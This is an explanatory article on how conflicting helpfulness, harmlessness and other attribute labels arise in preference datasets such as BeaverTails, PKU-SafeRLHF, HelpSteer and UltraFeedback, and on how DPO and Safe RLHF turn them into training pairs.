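# Conflicting labels in multi-attribute preference datasets

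## What does it mean for two labels on the same pair to conflict?

Language models usually go through a late stage of training on comparisons. An annotator (a person or another language model) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the picked response (labelled "chosen") and the other response (labelled "rejected") make up a preference pair. Training on many thousands of these pairs shifts the model toward the kind of response annotators pick.

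"Better" is a vague instruction because a response can be useful but dangerous, safe but useless, or correct but four times longer than it needs to be. Many datasets therefore rate attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty or verbosity separately. These ratings often favour different responses in the same pair, which is a preference conflict. Standard training methods still need one chosen and one rejected response, so someone has to decide how to handle the pair.

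Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products they can mix to remove limescale. Response A suggests several combinations, explains what each one does, and mentions only near the end that bleach must be kept away from acids. Response B only tells the user never to mix cleaning products. An annotator rates both responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and harmlessness, where a higher harmlessness score means a safer response. A gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and B gets 2 and 4. A therefore has a score margin (its lead on a single attribute) of two points on helpfulness, and B has a margin of one point on harmlessness. The ratings on both attributes seem reasonable, but they favor different responses.

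Published examples tend to be starker. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The response that follows the request more completely and is better structured is labeled more helpful, and the other is labeled more harmless.

### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some link between "people picked A" and a quantity that a computer can adjust. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that annotators pick the higher-scoring response more often, but not always:

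$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, annotators split 50/50. If A's reward is higher by 1, about 73% of them pick A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88% do. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these percentages.

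A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a whole response. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which raises the number for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. When annotators give ratings on a scale, most trainers first reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" and drop the size of the gap, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For the cleaning question, this leaves only "A" for helpfulness and "B" for harmlessness, and loses the fact that A's lead was twice as large as B's.

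In the older method, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the reference model, which is the same model before preference training.

### The DPO loss

In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem has a known best answer. If the goal is a high reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model, then the ideal model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

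$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability, scale it up if the reward is high, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that all the probabilities add up to one. A large $\beta$ makes drift expensive and keeps the model close to where it started. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

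Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $y_1$, $y_2$ for the two responses, what is left is

$$z = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right]$$

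and $\sigma(z)$ is the probability, implied by the model's own weights, that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. When $y_1$ is the chosen response, the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$, and training minimises its average over the dataset.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives response A a log-probability of −120 and response B one of −60 (B is much shorter, and longer texts have lower total probabilities). Some training then raises A's log-probability by 6, to −114, and lowers B's by 4, to −64, so $z = 0.1 \times (6 + 4) = 1$ and $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.73. The model is still far more likely to write B word for word than A, but $z$ measures only the change since the reference model. At the start of training, $z$ is 0 for every pair.

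DPO is also an offline method: the pairs come from a fixed dataset, and nobody judges new responses along the way.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each attribute its own DPO loss, with its own winner and loser. With A as $y_1$ and B as $y_2$, the helpfulness loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ and the harmlessness loss is $-\log \sigma(-z)$. At $z = 1$ these are 0.31 and 1.31. The labels conflict because raising $z$ lowers the helpfulness loss and raises the harmlessness loss.

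DPO fits one implicit reward, which can put A above B or B above A but not both. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that there is usually no single scoring function that reproduces every attribute's ordering of the candidate responses, so a single binary label per pair loses information about the trade-off.

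### Three disagreements with one name

Researchers use "conflict" for at least three kinds of disagreement, so conflict rates from different papers may not be comparable.

The simplest kind of conflict is a disagreement between two attribute labels on one pair, as with A and B. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) both call a pair conflicting if any two of its attribute labels differ. One differing label out of five is enough, so the number of conflicting pairs tends to grow as a dataset adds attributes, even if the responses are no more contentious.

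Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, handle ties by dropping a pair from an attribute's data when both responses score the same on it. They compute the conflict rate only over pairs that have a label on both attributes. They also had to decide which direction counts as good for each attribute. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness conflicts with verbosity in 23% of these pairs if longer responses are counted as better and in 77% if shorter ones are, with the same ratings in both cases. For an attribute like verbosity, the conflict rate therefore depends partly on which direction the researcher chose.

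In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead define conflict as a disagreement between an attribute label and the holistic label, which records a single judgement of which response is better overall. If an annotator has to name the better of A and B overall, picking A contradicts the harmlessness label and picking B contradicts the helpfulness label. So whenever two attribute labels disagree, at least one of them also disagrees with the holistic label. But attribute labels can disagree with the holistic label even when they agree with each other. For example, every attribute label could favour A while the annotator prefers B for its tone, which nobody rated.

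Zhang and colleagues add that conflicts, as they define them, come mostly from poor data quality rather than from real incompatibility between attributes. That is a strong claim to include in a definition, and it doesn't fit the cleaning question very well, where both ratings seem reasonable.

The remaining kind of conflict involves reward models, and it arises because many pairs have a label for only one attribute. Suppose annotators compared A and B only on helpfulness and preferred A. The dataset then has no harmlessness label that could conflict with the helpfulness label. A researcher can fill the gap by training a harmlessness reward model on other pairs and using it to score A and B. If B scores higher, the pair counts as conflicting. Zhang and colleagues do this in practice, whatever their definition, because they have no ground-truth overall reward to compare with. They train a small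 reward model for each attribute, use it to score the pairs that annotators labelled for other attributes, and add up the results.

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) also use reward models in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*. They say a pair has reward consistency if the chosen response gets a strictly higher reward than the rejected one on every attribute. Using reward models lets them report how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in HelpSteer2, whose annotators never rated harmlessness.

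A conflict of this kind is only as reliable as the reward models that produce the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that reward models tend to favour longer responses regardless of quality, and they add a length penalty and rebalance their training data to counter this bias. A harmlessness model with the same bias could easily score the long response A above the short response B, and the conflict would not be counted.

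A conflict rate also has to be compared with chance, since two unrelated scorers would disagree on about half of all pairs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses no human labels and measures how often two reward models order the same pair of generated responses alike. On a summarisation task they agree on about 44% of pairs, so they conflict on about 56%, which is close to chance. The paper counts this task among those whose attributes barely conflict, in contrast to a dialogue task where the reward models systematically disagree.

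### Same pair or different prompts

How a dataset was built determines which of these disagreements can be observed in it. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators saw two responses to one prompt and ranked them separately for harmlessness and for helpfulness. Li and colleagues describe this design as common, with the same prompts and responses used for every attribute and only the labels differing, which keeps the annotators' work simple. It also lets researchers count conflicts between labels directly.

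*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and very influential dataset in which each pair has only one label, so no pair can have conflicting labels. Crowdworkers labelled helpfulness and harmlessness in two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The prompts in the two halves of the data are therefore quite different.

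The tension still shows up in the models. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two attributes scored far below chance (50%) on the other, which means they systematically picked the wrong response. Training on both datasets together largely fixed this in their experiments, especially for larger models. But the fix may be less complete than it looked. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report that reward models trained on both attributes often do worse than those trained on one.

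Some designs fall in between. Vu and colleagues buy labels one at a time, so a pair may have a label on one attribute, some, or all. A conflict is visible only on pairs with at least two labels.

Because of this difference, a rule such as "throw out the conflicting pairs" can run directly on data in the style of *Safe RLHF*, but it removes nothing from data in the style of Bai and colleagues until a reward model supplies the missing labels.

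### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

A pair is easy to compare, even with many attributes, when one item Pareto dominates the other. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines this as one list of scores being at least as high as the other in every entry and strictly higher in at least one. The Pareto front of a set consists of the members that no other member dominates.

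Response A has the scores (4, 3) and response B has (2, 4). A scores higher on the first attribute and B on the second, so their labels conflict and neither response dominates the other. In general, if two responses have different scores, their attribute labels conflict exactly when neither response dominates the other.

A further response, C, names the safe combinations, says plainly at the top which products must never be mixed and why, and recommends a single product for limescale. It scores 5 on both attributes.

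| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | C |
| B | 2 | 4 | C |
| C | 5 | 5 | none |

With only A and B available, both are on the front. Once C exists, it is the only response on the front. The labels don't conflict on C–A or C–B, since C is preferred on both attributes. So the conflict between A and B came from those two responses, and it didn't show that a good answer to this question has to give up safety for usefulness. It is much harder to imagine a response like C for the serial killer question.

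Dominance allows ties, but reward consistency doesn't. If B had scored 4 on helpfulness instead of 2, it would dominate A, but the pair would fail Xu and colleagues' strict test because the helpfulness scores would be tied. Li and colleagues call a response "Pareto-optimal" if it is strictly better than both original responses on every attribute, as C is. In standard usage, a response is Pareto-optimal if no other response in the set dominates it, so A and B would both qualify if they were the only two.

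The same vocabulary applies to whole models. Each model is a point whose coordinates are its average scores on each attribute over many test prompts. (Chen and colleagues state the definition for losses, where lower is better, so their inequalities are reversed.) Most multi-attribute methods produce a family of models, each trained with a different attribute weight, meaning the share of importance given to one attribute when several are combined. Papers compare methods by which family reaches the better front. As *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains, several attributes give only a partial ordering. If one model is more helpful and another is safer, their scores alone can't determine which is better, so someone has to decide how much each attribute counts.

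## How were the main multi-attribute datasets labelled?

In most of the datasets below, annotators rated each attribute separately, which leaves whoever trains the model to decide how to trade the attributes off against each other. Annotators who give one overall verdict on a pair have to make that trade-off themselves, and they rarely record how they did it. The datasets differ a lot in who did the rating, what the prompts were, and whether they cover safety.

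By contrast, HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset from Bai and colleagues, uses different prompts for each attribute, so no pair has both labels.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

A group at Peking University set out to get both labels on the same responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how they started from red-team prompts published by the AI company Anthropic. People had written these questions to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. The group kept the opening question of each conversation and had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on Meta's Llama, answer it several times. *Safe RLHF*, from the same group, reports that 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses on an evaluation set were harmful, so several answers to one question will often include both safe and unsafe ones.

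More than 70 college-educated crowdworkers labelled the data in two stages. They first read each response together with its question and checked it against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They labelled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Because they judged the question and response together, a sensible refusal of a harmful question counts as safe. They then saw several responses to one prompt, with the safety labels attached, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

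This procedure defines helpfulness without regard to harm, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful. That makes conflicts likely by design on red-team prompts. The harmlessness ranking must also place every safe response above every unsafe one. The first stage therefore decides the harmlessness label when exactly one response in a pair is safe, and the ranking adds information only when both responses have the same safety label.

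The larger release has 361,903 comparisons for each attribute, but they cover only 16,851 prompts with about six distinct responses each. Six responses to one prompt can form 15 pairs, so many comparisons reuse the same texts.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) kept the two stages and changed most of the rest. Language models wrote at least 77.6% of the prompts. These came mainly from a 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model that the researchers asked for harmful requests of increasing severity. Three smaller Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama, wrote the responses. For each prompt, the researchers generated one response and ten further candidates, then paired the first with one of the candidates least similar to it. The two responses in a pair therefore differ more than two random answers from one model would.

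The harm categories grew from 14 to 19, and each unsafe response also got one of three severity levels. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm requires intervention by the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

The labelling team was smaller, at 28 full-time annotators, and worked with OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 suggested labels with an analysis, which the annotators used to refine their own judgements. It also did the first quality check, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% of the sampled labels passed. Using GPT-4 this way probably made the labels more consistent, but it also means they aren't purely human judgements, because GPT-4 influenced both the annotators' choices and which batches were accepted.

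The dataset has 166,800 preference records. Some have two separate labels ("dual preference"), and others have a holistic label ("single preference").

Two published examples show how annotators applied the separate labels. In one, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators preferred the second response on both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the first did more of what the user asked, so they did not always treat compliance as helpfulness. In the other example, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses help. The more detailed one won on helpfulness and lost on harmlessness. Both are labelled unsafe at the "severe" level, so neither the safety label nor the severity level distinguishes them.

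### HelpSteer and its successors

The HelpSteer datasets come from Nvidia and break helpfulness itself into parts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, wanted to stop models from learning shortcuts such as "longer is better", which a bare preference label does nothing to rule out. They had annotators rate every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, as an overall rating
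- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors
- coherence, meaning clear and consistent expression
- complexity, meaning how much expertise it would take to write the response
- verbosity, meaning how much detail it includes

Helpfulness is thus close to an overall label, and the other four attributes together account for 73% of its variance. A conflict between helpfulness and verbosity in this dataset is more like a mismatch between one attribute and the overall label than a conflict between two goals.

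The prompts were mostly tasks such as summarising, rewriting or extracting information, often with a long reference text. One in-house model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, rated the responses separately rather than comparing them. This takes less work than comparing every pair, because the number of ratings grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. But only one annotator rated each response, so a difference in score between two responses may partly reflect one annotator being stricter than another.

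Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the attributes and the 0–4 scale and fixed much of this. At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the first helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. Annotators now rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that the scores would better reflect the gap between them. The prompts came mainly from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The responses came from several Nvidia models of different sizes, from the open model Mixtral and, for about 6%, from people. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded roughly half of the annotations.

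Better models and stricter rating changed what the attributes measure in HelpSteer2. The average coherence score rose to 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room for one response to beat another on this attribute. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, so the two ratings are nearly the same. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. The five attributes therefore provide fewer than five independent ratings, and verbosity and complexity vary most freely.

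Nvidia then released a single overall judgement for each pair of responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). After rating the attributes, annotators had chosen a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and written a short justification. The new label picked up differences that the ratings had missed, as 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent winner. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher than one trained on all five attributes (93.0 against 92.4) on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response. The five-attribute model did better on the test's hardest chat questions (85.5 against 84.2). One advantage the paper lists for training on helpfulness alone is that the attributes can no longer conflict.

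*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped the attribute ratings. Annotators gave only a preference score from −3 to +3 and a justification of one or two sentences. The responses came from 17 models, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged them. Annotators had relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code. The instructions still covered some attributes. Annotators judging code, for example, had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Only the written justifications might show how they weighed style against correctness.

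HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 all lack a harmlessness rating, and the last two also exclude unsafe content. Researchers still use the original attribute ratings. For example, *ORBIT* (2026), which steers a model without retraining it, uses HelpSteer to test whether responses can become more helpful, more coherent and shorter at once.

### UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotators with GPT-4. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from 17, answer each one. To vary the responses further, they gave the models different guiding principles, such as being truthful or helpful. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty, which here means admitting uncertainty when the model doesn't know. GPT-4 had a written description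 of each score level, saw all four responses at once, and had to give reasons for its scores.

UltraFeedback also has an overall score for each response, from a separate step in which GPT-4 critiqued one response at a time. This score is not an average of the four attribute scores and was produced under different conditions, so it can disagree with them for reasons unrelated to trade-offs between attributes.

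Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged attribute scores and another on the overall scores, then tested both on four sets of human preferences. On three of the sets, the two models scored within a point of each other. On WebGPT, which compares long answers to questions, the attribute model got 65.2% right and the overall model 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that scoring attributes separately may have made the assessment more precise, or that seeing four responses together may have kept GPT-4's standards consistent, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

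An AI judge is cheap enough to produce over a million pieces of feedback, but it has its own bias. GPT-4, the judge, was also one of the 17 models that wrote the responses, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it prefers its own answers and those of models trained to sound like it. This preference could raise or lower all four attribute scores together, which would hide conflicts between them.

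The table lists the main facts. The count for HH-RLHF is the one given by Wang and colleagues for comparison with HelpSteer.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels | Prompts | Responses from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | One choice per pair, on one attribute | Separate sets for helpfulness and harm | Early language models | About 338,000 conversations |
| BeaverTails | 70+ crowdworkers | Safety label; two rankings | Red-team questions | Alpaca-7B | 361,903 comparisons per attribute |
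| PKU-SafeRLHF | 28 annotators with GPT-4 | Safety label; severity; separate and holistic preferences | Mostly model-written harmful requests | Three Alpaca models | 166,800 preference records |
| HelpSteer | About 200 annotators | Five attributes, 0–4 | Mostly tasks with reference texts | One Nvidia model | 37,120 responses |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 annotators | Five attributes, 0–4; later a verdict from −3 to +3 | Mostly ShareGPT | Nvidia models, Mixtral, people | 21,362 responses |
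| HelpSteer3 | 6,400+ annotators | One verdict, −3 to +3 | ShareGPT and WildChat (logged chatbot conversations) | 17 models | 40,476 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four attributes, 1–5; overall score | Six public datasets | 17 models | 255,864 responses |

### Does separate labelling produce better models?

The cleaning products example from the previous section illustrates the argument for separate labels. An annotator who must choose the better response overall has to decide whether two points of helpfulness outweigh one point of harmlessness. Another annotator may decide differently, and the dataset records only "A" or "B". Annotators who answer separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness don't have to make that decision, and a developer can later try several weightings on the same data.

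*Safe RLHF* offers some evidence for labelling attributes separately. When its annotators gave a single overall label, researchers checking a 10% sample approved fewer than 80% of the labels, compared with at least 90% when the labels were separate. Annotators also agreed with each other slightly less often when giving a single label. However, the paper's appendix says that crowdworkers may struggle to understand "artificially decoupled" attributes, and the team wrote two guides to explain them. Separate labels spare annotators from weighing helpfulness against harm, but they require annotators to rate good instructions for a crime as helpful, which people don't naturally do.

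The more direct test is whether models come out better. PKU-SafeRLHF allows one, since its annotators gave both kinds of label to the same pairs. Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on each kind and measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before training:

| Model | Single preference: helpfulness | Single preference: harmlessness | Dual preference: helpfulness | Dual preference: harmlessness |
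|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 6 points in five and by 0.4 points for harmlessness on Alpaca1.

The single-preference and dual-preference models also differed in how they were trained. The single-preference models went through ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward model. The dual-preference models used the *Safe RLHF* algorithm, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. It then maximises helpfulness while trying to keep the average harm score below a limit, using a penalty that rises when responses are too harmful and falls once they are safe enough. The cost model is also trained on the safety labels, which the ordinary reward model doesn't use. The separate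 labels, the extra safety information or the more elaborate algorithm could each explain the gain.

There is reason to think the algorithm matters. *Safe RLHF* compared its adjustable penalty with seven fixed penalties, all using separately trained helpfulness and cost models, and even the best fixed penalties did worse. An earlier result in *BeaverTails* also suggests this. Safe RLHF on separate labels beat the original Alpaca-7B 85.6% of the time on helpfulness and 82.6% on harmlessness. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixed label won only 65.1% and 68.6% of the time, which *BeaverTails* attributes to the ambiguity of mixed labels. But ordinary reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF, which has quite different prompts and labels, scored almost the same (64.9% and 66.2%). If mixed labels were the main problem, it would be a bit of a coincidence for the two datasets to give such similar results.

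Data quality may matter more than whether the labels are separate or single. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, all three Alpaca models scored lower on both attributes when trained on BeaverTails' separate labels than when trained on the newer dataset's single labels. For Alpaca2, harmlessness was 63.8% with BeaverTails' labels and 88.6% with the newer ones.

A cleaner experiment would run the same algorithm on each kind of label for the same pairs. Testing DPO would be especially useful, since all of these comparisons used reinforcement learning. So far, separate labels with Safe RLHF have beaten single labels with ordinary reinforcement learning. That is a decent reason to collect separate labels but a weak basis for estimating how much they help.

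### Which way do the signs point?

Anyone who reuses these datasets has to check which direction counts as good. *Safe RLHF* marks a harmful response +1 and a harmless one −1. In its harmlessness data, the "winner" $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the two. This is the reverse of what most readers would assume, but it makes sense inside the method, because the cost model $C$ is supposed to give harmful responses high scores. Its loss for a pair, leaving out a small regularisation term, is

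$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_l$ is the less harmful response and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two signs. The first term pushes the more harmful response's cost above the other's. The last two fix where zero lies. A harmful response with a cost of 2 and a harmless one with a cost of −2 both give $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88, and so a small loss. A cost above zero then means "unsafe", which the algorithm needs in order to set its limit.

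If someone trains a model with DPO on such data and treats the winner as the chosen response, the model would learn to prefer the more harmful answer. *Safe RLHF*'s notation would also make response A, the riskier one in the cleaning example, the winner on harmlessness. A wins on helpfulness too, so a script that compares the two winners would report agreement on a pair that actually conflicts. Across a whole dataset, the script would swap conflicts and agreements, which inverts the conflict rate, as also happens when researchers count verbosity the other way round.

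*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which extends DPO to several attributes, flips the sign back by using $-C$ as its harmlessness reward, where $C$ is the cost model released with BeaverTails. *PKU-SafeRLHF* uses both conventions. Its formulas call the more harmful response the winner, but its printed examples write "A < B" for harmlessness when B is the safer one. BeaverTails always ranks a safe response above an unsafe one for harmlessness, so one can check the sign by confirming that the safe response is the chosen one in pairs with one of each.

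The Nvidia datasets have milder versions of the problem. A positive score in HelpSteer2-Preference or HelpSteer3 favours the second response. A verbosity score of 4 in HelpSteer means that the response is very long, not that it is very good. The original HelpSteer work set all five attributes, including verbosity, to their maximum when generating responses, whereas *ORBIT* lowers verbosity.

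## How are separate scores turned into chosen and rejected responses?

DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, so whoever trains the model has to pick a rule that converts separate scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, into a single preference. The choice of rule matters most when the labels conflict, because if one response Pareto dominates the other, any rule that adds up the scores with positive weights picks the same winner.

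In the cleaning example, response A scored 4 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and response B scored 2 and 4. Small changes to the rule are enough to swap the labels:

| Rule | A's score | B's score | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 4 | 2 | A |
| Harmlessness only | 3 | 4 | B |
| Mean of the two | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
| Weighted sum (helpfulness 0.3, harmlessness 0.7) | 3.3 | 3.4 | B |
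| Mean, with a minimum margin of 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Neither (pair dropped) |

### One set of pairs per attribute

One option is to build a separate training set for each attribute. The response with the higher score on that attribute is chosen, and a tied pair is dropped from that attribute's set but can stay in the others. A and B produce two pairs: A over B in the helpfulness set and B over A in the harmlessness set. This keeps the conflict visible but postpones deciding which response the model should prefer.

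A trainer can also keep one attribute and ignore the rest. For DPO on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose the response with the higher helpfulness score and discarded pairs with equal scores. That left 7,221 of roughly 10,150 training pairs, a loss of about 29%. Some of the tied responses probably weren't equally helpful, as Nvidia's later direct comparisons of the same pairs suggest.

Ignoring the other attributes caused few problems here because helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly the same in HelpSteer2. DPO on these pairs raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.603 to 0.632, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that overlap. The same rule would be a bad idea on BeaverTails, where annotators rated helpfulness without regard to harm.

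*Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) imitates a dataset pooled from many sources. It takes one pair per prompt from UltraFeedback and uses a randomly drawn attribute to decide the label. It varies how often each attribute is drawn to produce versions with conflict levels of 10%, 20% and 30%. The label for A and B would depend on the draw, and ordinary DPO would train on it as if every attribute agreed.

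### Means and weighted sums

Averaging the attributes gives each response a single score. A becomes the chosen response because its two-point lead on helpfulness outweighs B's one-point lead on harmlessness. Averaging gives a point of helpfulness the same weight as a point of harmlessness, though no annotator decided that they were equal. It also counts overlapping attributes twice. In a mean of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, helpfulness and correctness would make up two-fifths of the total even though they measure almost the same thing.

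Averaging needs a score on every attribute for every response. Zhang and colleagues note that with four attributes this takes four times as many annotations as one label per pair, so they estimate the missing scores with reward models. These models may use very different scales, and the one with the widest spread of scores would dominate the sum. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues divide each model's score gaps by a fixed quantile of that model's gaps and clip the result to between −1 and 1.

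A weighted sum makes the exchange rate between attributes explicit. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the scores are

$$A = 4w + 3(1-w) = 3 + w, \qquad B = 2w + 4(1-w) = 4 - 2w$$

A wins when $3 + w > 4 - 2w$, that is, when $w$ is above one third. At exactly one third, both responses score 3.33 and tie. With two attributes scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5, a helpfulness weight below 0.2 means the response with the higher harmlessness score always wins, because a one-point lead on harmlessness outweighs even a four-point lead on helpfulness.

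Two responses can tie on a mean or a weighted sum because their scores are identical or because differences on separate attributes cancel out. Two responses that both score (3, 3) tie on the mean, and so do responses that score (5, 1) and (1, 5). The first pair shows no preference on either attribute, while the second has the sharpest conflict the scale allows. A script that drops ties removes both kinds of pair.

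### The published HelpSteer weights

Nvidia's reward models predict a separate score for each of the five HelpSteer attributes, and a weighted sum turns these into one reward. Wang and colleagues published the weights for a 70-billion-parameter and a 340-billion-parameter model. They also define a "goodness" score that uses only three attributes.

| Attribute | 70B model | 340B model | Goodness score | Standard deviation of human ratings |
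|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.76 |

The paper prints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", which is probably a misprint for 0.3. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which covers the same reward model, mentions a weighted sum without giving the weights and cites the HelpSteer2 paper for details.

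To build training pairs, Wang and colleagues took 20,000 prompts, generated ten responses to each with a model already trained with DPO, and scored every response with the 70B reward model. For each prompt, the response with the highest goodness score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. They picked the score's three weights because these best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect that benchmark's mix of chat, safety and reasoning tests rather than a considered view of how much correctness should matter. If they tuned the full five-attribute weights on the same prompts, as seems likely, their RewardBench results are also somewhat inflated.

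An attribute's effect on the ranking depends on how much its ratings vary as well as on its weight. Correctness has less than twice the weight of coherence in the goodness score, but human ratings of correctness vary about twice as much, so a typical difference in correctness moves the score roughly three and a half times as far (0.8 × 1.27 against 0.45 × 0.65). Since helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide, the goodness score mostly ranks responses by one quality, which makes it a weak test of how to settle real conflicts.

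### The overall score and the UltraFeedback fault

With a holistic label, there is no need to choose weights, because the annotator has already made the trade-off between attributes. The quality of the pairs then depends entirely on that label, which caused problems in UltraFeedback.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used UltraFeedback to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO. For each of about 64,000 prompts, they used the highest-scoring of the four responses as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. Their paper describes the score as a mean. Argilla, a company that makes software for labelling and inspecting data, reports that the released pairs came from the overall score, which GPT-4 gave after critiquing each response separately. Argilla examined the released pairs, so its account is probably right.

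Argilla's staff sorted the chosen responses by rating and read from the top. Some responses had an overall score of 10, the highest possible, but a very negative written critique. They soon found hundreds of these and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Bad responses had gone into the training data as examples to imitate. Argilla reported the bug to the UltraFeedback maintainers and told the Zephyr team.

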